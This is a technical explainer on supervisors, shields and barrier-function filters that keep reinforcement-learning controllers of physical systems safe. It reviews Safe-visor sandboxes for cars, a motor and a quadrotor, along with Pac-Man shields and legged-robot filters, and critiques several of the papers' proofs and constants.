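Here x and u are the state and command of the plant, and x̂ and û are those of its finite abstraction. For the cars, the function raises the follower's command by about 0.76 for every 0.1 by which the real distance exceeds the abstract distance, so the follower catches up.

Zhong and colleagues use an (ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic relation to specify how close the plant and the abstraction stay. The relation is a set of pairs (x, x̂) in which the outputs of the two models differ by at most ε. The output is the quantity the safety rule concerns, such as the distance between the cars. For any pair in the set and any permitted command û, the interface function must supply a command u that keeps the next pair of states in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The initial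 states must also form a pair in the set. At each step, the outputs therefore stay within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the previous pair was in the set.

In the room example, ε is 0.05 °C and δ is zero, because both rooms have the same noise. After each step, the computer can find the noise by subtracting the predicted temperature from the measured one, then apply it to the model room. This works only if the sensor is exact and the model of the plant is correct.

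A positive δ is useful when the abstraction cannot reproduce the effect of the noise. The two-car abstraction leaves out the leader's speed, so an unusually strong disturbance could open a gap of any size. Zhong and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which lets them ignore the strongest 1% of disturbances when they choose ε.

### What ε and δ cost

Both numbers make the calculated risk higher. For a rule with a failure to avoid, the least risk with one more step to go is

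V*ₙ₊₁(x̂, q) = min over û of [δ + (1 − δ) Σ T(x̂′ | x̂, û) V*ₙ(x̂′, q′)]

The sum runs over all abstract states x̂′, and V* is 1 whenever the automaton has failed. The term δ counts every loss of the relation as an accident, even though the plant may remain safe. To choose q′, the computer finds all the automaton states that outputs within ε of the abstract one could lead to, and uses the worst of them. For a rule with a goal, the computer calculates the probability of success in the same cautious way.

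A given δ lowers the guaranteed probability of success more over a longer horizon. The cars start in the "near" range, so the starting distance counts as the first reading and the follower needs three more. With a δ of 0.01, the guaranteed probability of success can be at most 0.99³, or about 97%, which uses 3 percentage points of a 10% budget before the cars have encountered any danger. The motor runs for 21,000 steps with a budget of 0.1%, so even a δ of one in a million would add up to about 2.1%, more than 20 times the budget. Zhong and colleagues use a δ of zero for the motor.

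For the cars, ε is 0.7984, so an abstract distance counts as safely "near" only from 0.80 to 2.20 instead of from 0 to 3.

The same reasoning suggests how much the 2019 proof left out. The room's grid cells were 0.001 °C wide, so without corrections the gap could have reached about 0.01 °C in 40 steps. Even this small margin raises the fallback controller's risk in the first step, starting at 19.01 °C, from 0.81% to 0.93%, which uses up most of what was left of the 1% budget.

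### Two checks for each command

The fallback controller is designed to keep the plant and the abstraction close together. An unverified controller may not, and once the two drift apart, the calculated risks no longer apply to the plant. The supervisor therefore first looks for an abstract command û that would keep the two states in the relation with probability at least 1 − δ if the plant executed the proposed command. If there is none, it rejects the proposed command, even if the command is harmless.

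For the cars, the supervisor can do this quickly. It calculates where the command would take the cars on average and compares the result with each abstract command in turn, allowing a precomputed margin for noise and rounding. But a hand calculation from the published constants suggests that at most about half of the commands between −8 and 8 can pass this check in any given state, because the abstraction cannot reproduce sudden acceleration or braking.

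A command that passes goes on to a risk check, which extends the rule Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2019. As before, the estimated violation probability must be at most η. If several abstract commands correspond to the same real command, the supervisor uses the abstract command with the highest estimated risk.

### Rejected commands and the proof

Like the 2019 proof, the proof in the appendix to the 2021 paper has no separate argument for the steps at which the supervisor rejects a command. This gap is wider for rules with a goal, such as the rule for the cars. For the room, the product of past factors recorded the dangers the room had already survived. For a rule with a goal, the corresponding product is the probability that the plant has not yet reached the goal. Apart from a correction for δ, this probability stays at 1 until the goal is one step away, so the supervisor keeps no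 record of earlier dangers.

Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that a plant has to pass through three stages in three steps. At each stage, the unverified command has a 10% chance of wrecking the plant, while the fallback command carries no risk. The supervisor estimates the risk at 10% each time, which is within the 10% budget, so it accepts all three unverified commands. The plant reaches its goal with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and fails in the other 27.1% of runs. The repaired rule from the previous section, which carries a budget forward, would accept only the first command and keep the total risk at 10%.

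### Fewer state variables

A grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem often called the curse of dimensionality, which also limits supermartingale certificates. The table of transition probabilities grows even faster, because it needs an entry for every pair of cells under every command. With 100 cells per variable, each additional variable makes the table 10,000 times larger.

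Zhong and colleagues avoid most of it for the cars by using balanced truncation to replace the three state variables with one, which stands for the distance. Balanced truncation is a standard method that keeps the combinations of state variables that matter most for how the commands affect the output. The relation maps an abstract distance x̂ to a real distance of x̂, a follower's speed of 0.76x̂ and a leader's speed of zero. Any departure from these values counts as part of the gap.

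| Model of the two cars | States | Memory for the table |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | 101 | 1.55 MB |
| Three variables | 10⁶ | about 1.5 × 10⁵ GB |

Both tables are for a plant with only three variables. The small one would fit on a floppy disk with a little compression, and the large one would fill about 150 one-terabyte hard disks.

Leaving out the speeds reduces precision. The cells are 0.1 wide, so rounding moves the abstract distance by at most 0.05, but ε is 16 times as large. Most of the margin therefore comes from the missing speeds, and a finer grid would not remove it. The loss of precision depends on the plant. *Automata-based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems* (2021), the source of the method for finding such relations, includes another reduction from three variables to one, in which δ is only 0.001, a tenth of the value for the cars.

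However, the constants printed for the cars cannot all be right. An abstract distance of 10 corresponds to a real distance of 10 and a follower's speed of 7.6. With an abstract command of zero, the abstract distance stays at 10, but the real distance falls by 1.14, or by 0.90 if the follower brakes as hard as it can. After one step, the difference between the two distances is larger than ε even without noise, so the relation does not hold at this distance. This may be due to a misprint, but the guarantee for the cars is uncertain without the correct constants.

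### The simulations

Zhong and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of each plant.

| | Two cars | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified controller | random commands | trained by reinforcement learning |
| Violation budget | 10% | 0.1% |
| Horizon | 8 steps | 21,000 steps (7 minutes) |
| Runs that obeyed the rule, with the sandbox | at least 90% | 100% |
| Runs that obeyed the rule, unverified controller alone | 55.87% | 0% |
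| Acceptance rate | 27.27% | 84.73% |

The cars start 2.5 apart. On the strict reading of the rule, the follower must stay in the "near" range from the start, so the first three commands determine the outcome and the test is short. A hand calculation on this reading gives the random controller a success rate of about 57%, close to the simulated figure. If the follower could try again after leaving the range, the rate would have to be higher. Because random commands are not aimed at any goal, the acceptance rate of 27.27% does not measure how useful the sandbox would be to a good controller.

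The motor is a better test of usefulness, because its controller was trained to do a real task. Through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error and rewards good results, it was trained to hold the motor at 6.60 radians per second, slow it to 5.59 for 2,500 steps (50 seconds), and then return to the higher speed. Without the sandbox, the controller broke the safety rule in every run. The task didn't require this, since both target speeds are within the limits and the motor can hold either with a permitted current. With the sandbox, all 100,000 runs obeyed the rule. By the formula for counting test runs, this supports a violation probability below 0.003% with 95% confidence, but only for this controller, starting point and motor model.

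The simulations also did not test the memory in the motor's rule. The motor starts at 6.28 radians per second, already inside the range that triggers the narrow limits. Those limits therefore apply at every step, so the rule amounts to a fixed safe set like the one for the room.

The supervisor rejected about 3,200 of the 21,000 commands in an average run. Many of these rejections probably occurred while the target was 5.59 radians per second. That target is only 0.094 above the lower limit, which is less than the motor's ε of 0.114, so even if the abstraction reached the target exactly, the supervisor would have to assume that the real motor might already be too slow. If the supervisor rejected most commands during the 50 seconds at this target, the motor may have failed to follow that part of its task, even though the supervisor accepted almost 85% of commands overall.

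### Choosing the grid

A finer grid reduces ε. For the motor, the interface function shrinks the gap to about 57% of its size at each step, and rounding on a 40 × 40 grid adds at most 0.049. The two effects balance when

ε = 0.57ε + 0.049

which gives an ε of about 0.114. Halving the width of the cells halves the rounding error and therefore ε. Zhong and colleagues compared six grids, with 10,000 simulations for each. The third column below, which is not in the paper, shows how much of the narrow speed range, 1.57 radians per second wide, remains after subtracting ε at both ends.

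| Grid | ε | Speed range left | States | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.5021 | 0.57 | 101 | 0.24 ms |
| 20 × 20 | 0.2297 | 1.11 | 401 | 0.26 ms |
| 30 × 30 | 0.1518 | 1.27 | 901 | 0.32 ms |
| 40 × 40 | 0.1138 | 1.34 | 1,601 | 0.38 ms |
| 50 × 50 | 0.0911 | 1.39 | 2,501 | 0.44 ms |
| 60 × 60 | 0.0759 | 1.42 | 3,601 | 0.50 ms |

The finer grids also gave the fallback controller a lower guaranteed violation probability. Going from 10 to 20 cells per variable nearly doubles the usable speed range, while going from 50 to 60 adds only about 2%. The last few refinements could still matter for the motor's task. On the two finest grids, ε is smaller than the 0.094 gap between the lower target speed and the limit, so the supervisor might accept more commands there.

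The checks run fast enough for the motor, which needs a command every 20 milliseconds. The slowest check averaged half a millisecond on a desktop computer, although a cheap processor inside a real motor would be slower. Memory is a tighter limit than time. With 40 commands and 8 bytes per entry, the table takes about 0.8 GB for the 40 × 40 grid and about 4 GB for the 60 × 60 grid. Halving the cell width would multiply the table's size by 16, even though the plant has only two state variables.

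## A quadrotor following a ground vehicle: from simulation to hardware

The heated room, the road, the cars and the motor were all simulated. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues first ran their sandbox on a real machine, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that follows a ground vehicle. The drone has to stay within 50 cm of the vehicle on each of two horizontal axes, north and east, for one minute (600 steps of 0.1 seconds). The violation budget is 1% per axis, so the chance of a violation on at least one axis could be up to 2%.

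Each axis has its own sandbox and its own model:

position(k+1) = position(k) + 0.1 × speed(k) + 0.005(u(k) − a(k)) + 0.004w₁(k)

speed(k+1) = speed(k) + 0.1(u(k) − a(k)) + 0.045w₂(k)

The drone's position and speed are relative to the vehicle, in metres and metres per second. The command u(k) is the drone's acceleration, up to 2.5 m/s² in either direction, and a(k) is the vehicle's acceleration, up to 0.6 m/s². The noise terms w₁(k) and w₂(k) are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Zhong and colleagues found the noise sizes, 4 mm and 4.5 cm/s per step, through experiments with the drone.

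The north axis has an extra rule. If the drone comes within 30 cm of the vehicle, it must still be within 40 cm one step later and within 45 cm two steps later. To break this rule, the drone would have to move away at about 1 m/s. The sandbox's finite abstraction already treats relative speeds above 0.4 m/s as failures, so the extra rule probably makes little difference in flight.

### The vehicle as an opponent

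The designer knows the vehicle's maximum acceleration but not when it will accelerate. Treating the acceleration as random noise would require a probability distribution for the driver's habits. Zhong and colleagues instead treat the vehicle as an opponent that tries to make the drone fail and can choose any acceleration within its limit. A plant driven by random noise and two opposing players, here the drone's controller and the vehicle, is called a stochastic game.

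Suppose one step remains and the drone is 46 cm ahead of the vehicle, pulling away at 0.4 m/s. This table, calculated by hand from the model, shows the probability that the drone is more than 50 cm ahead after the step.

| Drone's command | Vehicle speeds up at 0.6 m/s² | Vehicle keeps its speed | Vehicle brakes at 0.6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake at 2.5 m/s² | 0.005% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| brake at 1.5 m/s² | 0.4% | 3% | 13% |
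| no acceleration | 23% | 50% | 77% |

The drone has to plan for the worst entry in each row, which here is always the last. It then picks the row whose worst entry is lowest, so it brakes fully and faces a risk of 0.9%. That risk is ten times what it would be if the vehicle kept its speed.

The computer repeats this choice backwards from the end of the horizon, as it did for the room. The least risk that the drone can guarantee is now

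V*ₙ₊₁(x̂, q) = min over û of max over â of Σ T(x̂′ | x̂, û, â) V*ₙ(x̂′, q′)

where x̂ is the state of the abstraction, q is the state of the automaton, and û and â are the moves of the drone and the vehicle. The order of the minimum and the maximum matters. The vehicle chooses second, with knowledge of the drone's command, which gives it an advantage that a real driver would not have.

The guarantee therefore requires only one assumption about the driver, that the vehicle's acceleration does not exceed 0.6 m/s². This limit is low, since ordinary cars can brake several times harder. If the vehicle exceeds it, the guarantee no longer applies.

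### Building the sandbox

The abstraction has 2,000 cells, each 2 cm by 2 cm/s, and one failure state. It has 25 drone commands and 12 vehicle accelerations. Including the vehicle's accelerations makes the table of transition probabilities 12 times larger, so the full table would take nearly 10 GB at 8 bytes per entry. The fallback controller comes from the method in *Automata-based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems*, which keeps the real position within 6.7 cm of the abstract one. *Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same drone, reports that the computation took about 1.2 hours for the east axis and 5.2 hours for the north axis. The extra rule explains most of the difference, because the north automaton has four states besides failure and the east automaton has one.

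Both papers limit the fallback controller's commands in the abstraction to 0.12 m/s², which must be a misprint. At that limit, a vehicle accelerating at 0.6 m/s² would get half a metre away from the drone in about 1.4 seconds, so a one-minute guarantee would be impossible. The intended limit is probably 1.2 m/s². By hand calculation, keeping the real drone close to the abstraction can take up to another 1.29 m/s², for a total just under the drone's maximum of 2.5 m/s².

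### Random commands in simulation

In the 2022 simulations, the unverified controller picked accelerations at random from the drone's full range. The drone started 20 cm from the vehicle on each axis and was moving away at 0.2 m/s. Without the sandbox, the controller failed in every run, usually letting the drone drift out of range within about two seconds. With the sandbox, the drone obeyed the rules in all 100,000 runs, and the supervisor accepted about 70% of the random commands.

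Random commands are dangerous mainly when they accumulate, which helps explain that acceptance rate. A single command changes the drone's speed by at most 0.25 m/s, and the fallback controller can correct the error over the next few steps.

The simulated vehicle also accelerated at random, rather than acting as an opponent. Zhong and colleagues explain that formulas for the worst possible driving are hard to derive. But the recursion already computes the vehicle's most dangerous move for each state and command in the abstraction. A simulated vehicle that made those moves would have been a much harder test of the guarantee.

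### The learned controller on the real drone

In the real flights, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning took the positions and velocities of the drone and the vehicle as input and produced a target position and velocity for the drone. A linear formula converted these targets into an acceleration, which the supervisor checked. The vehicle drove along a cloverleaf-shaped path.

The drone flew in a laboratory where a motion-capture system measured its position and velocity. The network, the supervisor and the fallback controller ran on a desktop computer, which sent the accelerations to the drone. The test therefore avoided the poor sensors and slow onboard processors that make outdoor flight difficult.

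The 2022 paper gives no success rates for the real flights, only a plot in which the drone strays more than 50 cm from the vehicle on the north axis when the network alone controls it. Zhong and colleagues added the rates in a 2023 paper, along with new simulations of the learned controller. The acceptance rates and timings for the real drone are identical in both papers, so the papers presumably describe the same flights.

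| | Random controller, simulated | Learned controller, simulated | Learned controller, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | random accelerations | clover-leaf path | clover-leaf path |
| Number of runs | 100,000 | 10,000 | not stated |
| Safe with the sandbox | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safe without the sandbox | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Acceptance rate, east | 70.51% | 92.75% | 2.50% |
| Acceptance rate, north | 70.03% | 92.40% | 8.00% |
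| Average time per check, east | 2.4 ms | 3.1 ms | 4.2 ms |
| Average time per check, north | 2.4 ms | 3.3 ms | 3.4 ms |

The checks were fast enough, at a few milliseconds out of the 100 available per step.

The second and third columns give a much fairer comparison of simulation and hardware than the first and last, because both use a learned controller, the same kind of path and the same starting point. Between them, the acceptance rate drops from over 92% to 2.5% and 8%. The first and last columns, the only ones available in 2022, show a smaller drop, from 70% to a few percent, but it can't be attributed to the move to hardware because the controller, the starting point and the vehicle's path all changed as well.

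For the real drone, a safety rate of 100% means little without the number of flights. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 1% would take about 300 flights without a violation, or five hours in the air. The flights do show that the sandbox can run on a real drone and that the network was unsafe without it.

### Why the network did worse on the real drone

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the real drone did not match the model used to train the network. They had left noise and disturbances out of the training because including them made it hard for the training to converge. The sandbox's model, however, includes noise they measured on the real drone.

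A mismatch can also weaken the sandbox's guarantee. After each step, the sandbox treats any difference between the predicted and measured states as noise. But if the drone always responds a little late, for example, the resulting errors are neither random nor independent from step to step. The calculated risks could then be too low, and a handful of successful flights would not reveal this.

### What an acceptance rate of a few percent means

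In a one-minute flight, acceptance rates of 2.5% on the east axis and 8% on the north axis correspond to 15 and 48 accepted commands. The network therefore controlled both axes at once for at most 1.5 seconds in an average flight. For the rest of the minute, the fallback controller controlled at least one axis.

The drone still followed the vehicle because the safety rule requires it to stay close. A fallback controller that obeys this rule therefore already does much of what the network is meant to do. The network might follow the vehicle more closely or smoothly, but the papers do not compare tracking errors with and without it. So while the flights are good evidence that the sandbox can restrain a bad controller, they provide almost no evidence that it can make use of a good one.

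The simulations of the learned controller are more encouraging. The network never broke the rules, even without the sandbox, so all of the supervisor's rejections were unnecessary. It rejected 7% or 8% of the commands, or about 45 per minute on each axis. Zhong and colleagues attribute these rejections to the assumption that the vehicle will always make its most dangerous move. This rejection rate may be acceptable for many tasks.

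It is unclear how many of the rejections on the real drone were necessary. The supervisor rejects a command if it would separate the drone from its abstraction or if the estimated risk is too high, and the papers do not report the two reasons separately. The estimate also depends on the product of past factors, which can never rise, so a single dangerous moment early in a flight could have made the supervisor reject everything afterwards, including harmless commands. The past factors are especially pessimistic here because they assume that the vehicle made its worst move at every earlier step, even though the supervisor has since measured the vehicle's actual moves.

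### The proof in the 2023 paper

The construction in *Towards Safe AI* is nearly the same as in 2022. The supervisor's rule differs only in the meaning of η, which is now the lowest acceptable probability of success, 99%, instead of the highest acceptable probability of failure, 1%.

The paper's proof sketch has the same gap as the earlier versions, because it also omits the steps at which the supervisor rejects a command. Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Formal Methods for Sandboxing Controllers in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), gives the same explanation for the same theorem. Adding detail could not prove the theorem as stated, because the two-step counterexample from the section on the room heater also applies here, as a game in which the opponent has only one possible move.

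The room's limit of about twice the budget does not apply to the drone, because the drone's fallback controller cannot meet the budget from every safe state. A drone that is 49 cm ahead and pulling away at 0.4 m/s will almost certainly be more than 50 cm ahead at the next step, even under full braking. The theorem therefore does not establish the 1% limit, though the real flights were not necessarily dangerous.

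The repaired rule, which carries a budget b(k) from step to step, also works for games if the supervisor calculates the risk e(k) for the vehicle's worst move. After the step, it knows which move the vehicle really made and can calculate the risk e′(k) for that move, which is never higher than e(k). The new budget is

b(k+1) = V*(y) + b(k) − e′(k)

where y is the new state. As before, the budget stays the same on average, so the violation probability in the finite model cannot exceed 1%. This version, which is not in any of the papers, also returns the part of the budget that the supervisor had reserved for dangerous moves the vehicle did not make. Whether it would have raised the acceptance rate on the real drone depends on why the supervisor rejected so many commands.

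### Learning on the real machine

A learned controller that fails on hardware could continue training there, with a sandbox to prevent accidents. Mao, Cai and Sha did this with a four-legged robot in *Real-DRL* (2025). Sha invented the Simplex architecture, and Caccamo, a co-author of the Safe-visor papers, worked with all three on a related design the same year.

The supervisor lets the network control the robot, and learn by trial and error, within a region smaller than the safe set. When the robot reaches the edge of this region, a fallback controller takes over and brings it back. The network also learns from recordings of these rescues. The closer the robot is to danger, the larger the share of these recordings in the next training update. Without this rule, the network would train on few examples of dangerous situations, because they are rare.

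The fallback controller also adapts to the robot's surroundings. Each time it takes over, it updates a linear model of the robot from the latest sensor readings and computes a new control formula for the area around the current state. Mao and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot safe if the model's error stays below a known bound. If the error seems to exceed this bound, another mechanism estimates the error and tries to compensate for it. As with other Simplex designs, the proof does not give the probability of a safety violation under Gaussian noise.

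Mao and colleagues first trained networks in a simulator, with random delays and friction to prepare them for the real robot. A network trained with an existing method for safe learning broke the safety limits on the real robot, and so did a version that continued to learn there without a fallback controller. With the full design, the robot stayed within its limits. After 20 training runs of 15 seconds each, the robot walked safely in a demonstration with the fallback controller switched off. In further demonstrations with the full design, it withstood kicks, a sideways push and a load of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back. They give no failure rates for these tests.

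They also measured how much the network contributes, though only in simulation. On a course with rough and icy ground, the fallback controller alone took 55.5 seconds, while the full design took 45.3 seconds and used 19% less energy. Two existing designs that pair a network with a fallback controller failed on the same course. With one the robot fell, and with the other it hit an obstacle. These figures seem to come from one run per design, so they do not show how much the results vary.

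In another simulation, a network learned to balance a pole on a cart, and the fallback controller rarely had to intervene after about 50 training runs. A low acceptance rate at the start may therefore be temporary if the network can learn from its rejections. Zhong and colleagues kept their network fixed during the drone flights, though their sandbox would in principle allow it to learn during flight.

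## Shields and safety filters: other ways to restrict a learned controller

The sandboxes described so far mostly hand control to a fallback controller when they reject a command. Other designs leave the learned controller more choice. A shield removes dangerous actions and lets the controller choose from the rest, while a safety filter changes a dangerous command as little as it can.

### A shield for Pac-Man

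Shields suit plants with finitely many states and actions, such as the positions and moves in a board game. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) tested a shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player has to collect every dot in a maze without being caught by a ghost. In their model the ghosts move at random, with probabilities estimated by observing ghosts in small mazes.

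For each possible move a, a computer calculates R(a), the lowest probability of capture that the player can still achieve after making that move. The shield allows the move if

δ × R(a) ≤ R(safest move)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.5, a move may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one. If the moves have risks of 2%, 3% and 10%, the shield allows the first two and blocks the third. The safest move always passes, so the player is never left without a move.

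A full model of the game in one of the mazes would have about 10^50 states, because it would have to record which dots remain. The dots do not affect the danger, so the shield's model can omit them, which leaves about 10^12 states. To make the calculation feasible, Jansen and colleagues also looked only ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately.

They then trained a learning program for 300 games, with and without the shield. The program earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost one point for each step and 500 for being caught.

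| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without → with shield | Games won without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 → 535 | 4% → 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 → 254 | 4% → 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 → −41 | 1% → 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 → 340 | 0% → 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but in the largest one the player still won almost no games. Since a game ends only with a win or a capture, the ghosts caught it nearly every time. Its average score was 340 after a 500-point penalty, so it had collected at least 84 dots on average before being caught. The shield therefore delayed the capture but didn't prevent it.

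Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may add to the problem. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, the player can run away from either ghost alone, so both calculated risks can be low even though the player cannot escape.

The shield did better in a simulated warehouse, where a fork-lift truck had to deliver packages without hitting other trucks. Without a shield, the truck completed 16% of its runs. It completed 31% with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71% with a shield at the nearest eight. Shielding more crossings than that made little difference. If most of the danger is in a few known places, a designer can therefore save a lot of computation by shielding only those.

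### Why a relative limit does not bound the total risk

R(a) is calculated as if the player will make the safest possible moves from then on. A learning program may not do so, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still make a violation likely.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a Markov decision process (MDP), a model like the ones in this section, with random transitions that depend on the chosen action. A plant passes through three stages. In each of the first two, the controller can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of failure. The third stage has a 10% chance of failure whatever the controller does, so the lowest possible risk is 10%.

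If the controller takes the risky action in the first stage and plays safe afterwards, its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows this, because half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. In the second stage the numbers are the same, so the shield allows the risky action again. A controller that takes both risks fails with probability

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

Neither action alone doubled the minimum risk, but the two together nearly tripled it. With 20 such choices before the last stage instead of two, the violation probability would be about 89%.

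The rule also makes the shield stricter when the plant is safe than when it is in danger. Suppose a shield with δ = 0.5 looks one step ahead in the heated room. At 20 °C the safest setting has a risk of about 0.6 in a million, so the shield would block a command with a risk of 2 in a million. At 19.01 °C the safest setting has a risk of 0.81%, so the shield would accept a command with a risk of 1.6%.

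A fixed limit on the increase in risk works better in principle. If V*(x) is the least possible risk from state x, and no action may raise it by more than c on average, the violation probability over H steps is at most V*(x(0)) + cH. But to keep that bound within 1% over 600 steps, c can be at most about 1 in 60,000, so the shield must block any action that adds more risk than this, even if the controller takes no other risks. Heck and colleagues tested shields with a fixed limit on the increase, and several of them exceeded the permitted violation probability.

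### Shields that stay within a budget

A shield can do better by remembering how much risk the controller has already taken, but Heck and colleagues proved that even this has a limit. Suppose that the risk budget is 50% and a coin toss sends the plant left or right. On each side, the controller can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes a failure. A controller that would take the dangerous action on only one side, whether left or right, fails in half of all runs, which is within the budget, but one that would take it on both sides always fails.

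In any one run, the shield observes only one side. If it allows the dangerous action on both sides, some controllers will exceed the budget, but if it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with a controller that was within the budget. So no shield can enforce the budget on every controller without interfering with at least one that already meets it.

The designer has to decide in advance where the controller may use the budget. The repaired rule from the section on the room heater gives each side a budget of 50%, which is too little to allow the dangerous action on either. Its proof requires only that the budget stay the same on average, so a designer could assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right. The supervisor would then accept the dangerous action on the left.

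Heck and colleagues make this decision automatically, using a log of the controller's past choices. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the log one choice at a time. They calculate what the violation probability would be under the worst controller if the shield also allowed that choice, and add the choice only if the result is within the budget.

Designers can also build the shield while the plant is in use, as long as they update it only between runs. If they updated it during a run, the shield could allow the dangerous action on whichever side the coin toss had chosen, and the total risk would again be 100%.

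One of their tests used a simulated delivery drone on a grid, with 1,859 states, a budget of 20% and a controller that ignored safety.

| Shield | Violation probability | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed limit on the increase in risk | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% |
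| Built from a log, ignoring the history of the run | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The shield built from a log allowed three times as many actions as the strictest one and used the whole budget. Most of this gain depended on tracking the history of the run. The method works less well for erratic controllers. When the drone chose its actions at random, the same kind of shield allowed no more actions than the strictest one, probably because random runs seldom repeat a history already in the log.

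*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents another shield with a proven safety bound. It adds extra states and actions to the model, which may slow down learning. Like the shields by Heck and colleagues, it requires the designer to know the probabilities that matter for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes this requirement by estimating the probabilities from samples and allowing for the error in the estimates. Its safety bound holds with a stated level of confidence. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a learned model.

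### Choosing the nearest safe command

For plants with continuous states, such as a room or a drone, a barrier function avoids the need for a grid. It is a formula h(x) that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. For a plant without noise, the discrete-time condition is

h(x(k+1)) ≥ α h(x(k))

where α is between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the plant stays safe. A smaller α lets the plant approach the edge of the safe set faster. At each step, the filter finds the commands that meet the condition and applies the one closest to the learned controller's command.

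For the heated room, one possible choice is h(x) = 1 − (x − 20)², which is positive between 19 and 21 °C. Suppose α is 0.9 and the learned controller turns the heater off at 19.2 °C. Then h is 0.36, and the filter must keep it at 0.324 or more. With the heater off, the room would cool to 18.76 °C, so the filter raises the setting to 0.27, the lowest that meets the condition. The fallback controller by Zhong and colleagues would set the heater to nearly full power here.

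With the room's Gaussian noise, the guarantee no longer holds. A setting of 0.27 would bring the room to 19.18 °C without noise, but with noise there is about a 19% chance that the temperature falls below 19 °C. Designers usually respond by imposing the condition on the average value of h after the step, but here this raises the setting only to 0.29 and lowers the risk to about 16%. A condition on the average does not by itself make one step safe, so the designer has to work out how much risk it permits over the whole horizon.

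It is easier to do this with a nonnegative function B like the V of a supermartingale certificate, scaled to be at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose that the filter allows only commands for which

E[B(x(k+1))] ≤ B(x(k)) + c

The bound is then the same as for certificates:

P(the plant becomes unsafe within H steps) ≤ B(x(0)) + cH

If B(x(0)) = 0.01, c = 0.00001 and H = 600, the bound is

0.01 + 0.00001 × 600 = 0.016, or 1.6%

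At ten steps a second, this covers one minute. Over an hour, the same filter would have a bound of 37%.

A certificate applies to one fixed controller, while a filter enforces the condition on every command, so the bound holds for any learned controller. The designer must show that every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition.

The bound also assumes that every step uses its full allowance of c. A filter could carry any unused allowance over to later steps, as the repaired rule does with its budget. The averaging argument would still give a total of B(x(0)) + cH.

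As with certificates, the bound depends heavily on the choice of function. For the room filter above, B = 1 − h rises by up to 0.1 per step. If the room starts at 19.2 °C, the bound passes 100% at the fourth step. The filter may be much safer than that, but we can't prove it with this B.

### A four-legged robot on a narrow path

In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) tested such a filter on a detailed simulation of a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. The robot had to walk seven metres along a path one metre wide. If y is its distance from the middle of the path in metres, the barrier function is

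h = 0.25 − y²

The filter used a simple model with three state variables, two for the robot's position and one for its heading. A separate controller moved the legs. Cosner and colleagues treated both the effects of uneven ground and the difference between the simple model and the full simulation as random noise.

An ordinary filter calculates h at the average next position. This is too optimistic, because the average of y² is the square of the average y plus the variance of the noise. Cosner and colleagues therefore made the filter subtract 0.000548 from h, a correction they estimated from 15 minutes of simulated walking.

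They ran 50 walks with each of three controllers. The controller without a filter strayed furthest from the path, and the one with the corrected filter had the fewest and smallest violations. They give no failure rates, and 50 walks are too few to establish a low one. Even if none of the 50 walks had a violation, that would only show, at 95% confidence, that the probability of a violation per walk is below 6%.

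The proven bound does not settle the matter either. If the average of h after each step is at least α times its present value, Cosner and colleagues show that

P(the robot leaves the path within H steps) ≤ 1 − α^H × h(x(0)) / M

where M is the largest possible value of h. This is slightly tighter than B(x(0)) + cH with B = 1 − h/M. They set α to 0.99, and the walk takes 35 seconds at the commanded speed of 0.2 metres per second. For a robot that starts in the middle of the path, the bound would be about 30% if the filter acted once a second and 97% if it acted ten times a second. In several other simulations, Cosner and colleagues found that their bounds were much higher than the measured failure rates.

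The proof also assumes independent noise, but a robot that slips on one step can still be off balance on the next.

### A claim of certain safety that was wrong

Some researchers have claimed much stronger guarantees for barrier functions. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Andrew Clark, 2020) considers plants in which both the noise and the controller act continuously. Its Theorem 3 states that if the controller keeps the average rate of change of h at −h or above, the plant stays in the safe set forever with probability 1.

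*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) shows that this is false, correcting Clark's own earlier paper. The counterexample is Brownian motion, in which a point wanders at random with no tendency to go up or down. Let x be the point's position, the safe set be x ≥ 0, and h = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is greater than −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds.

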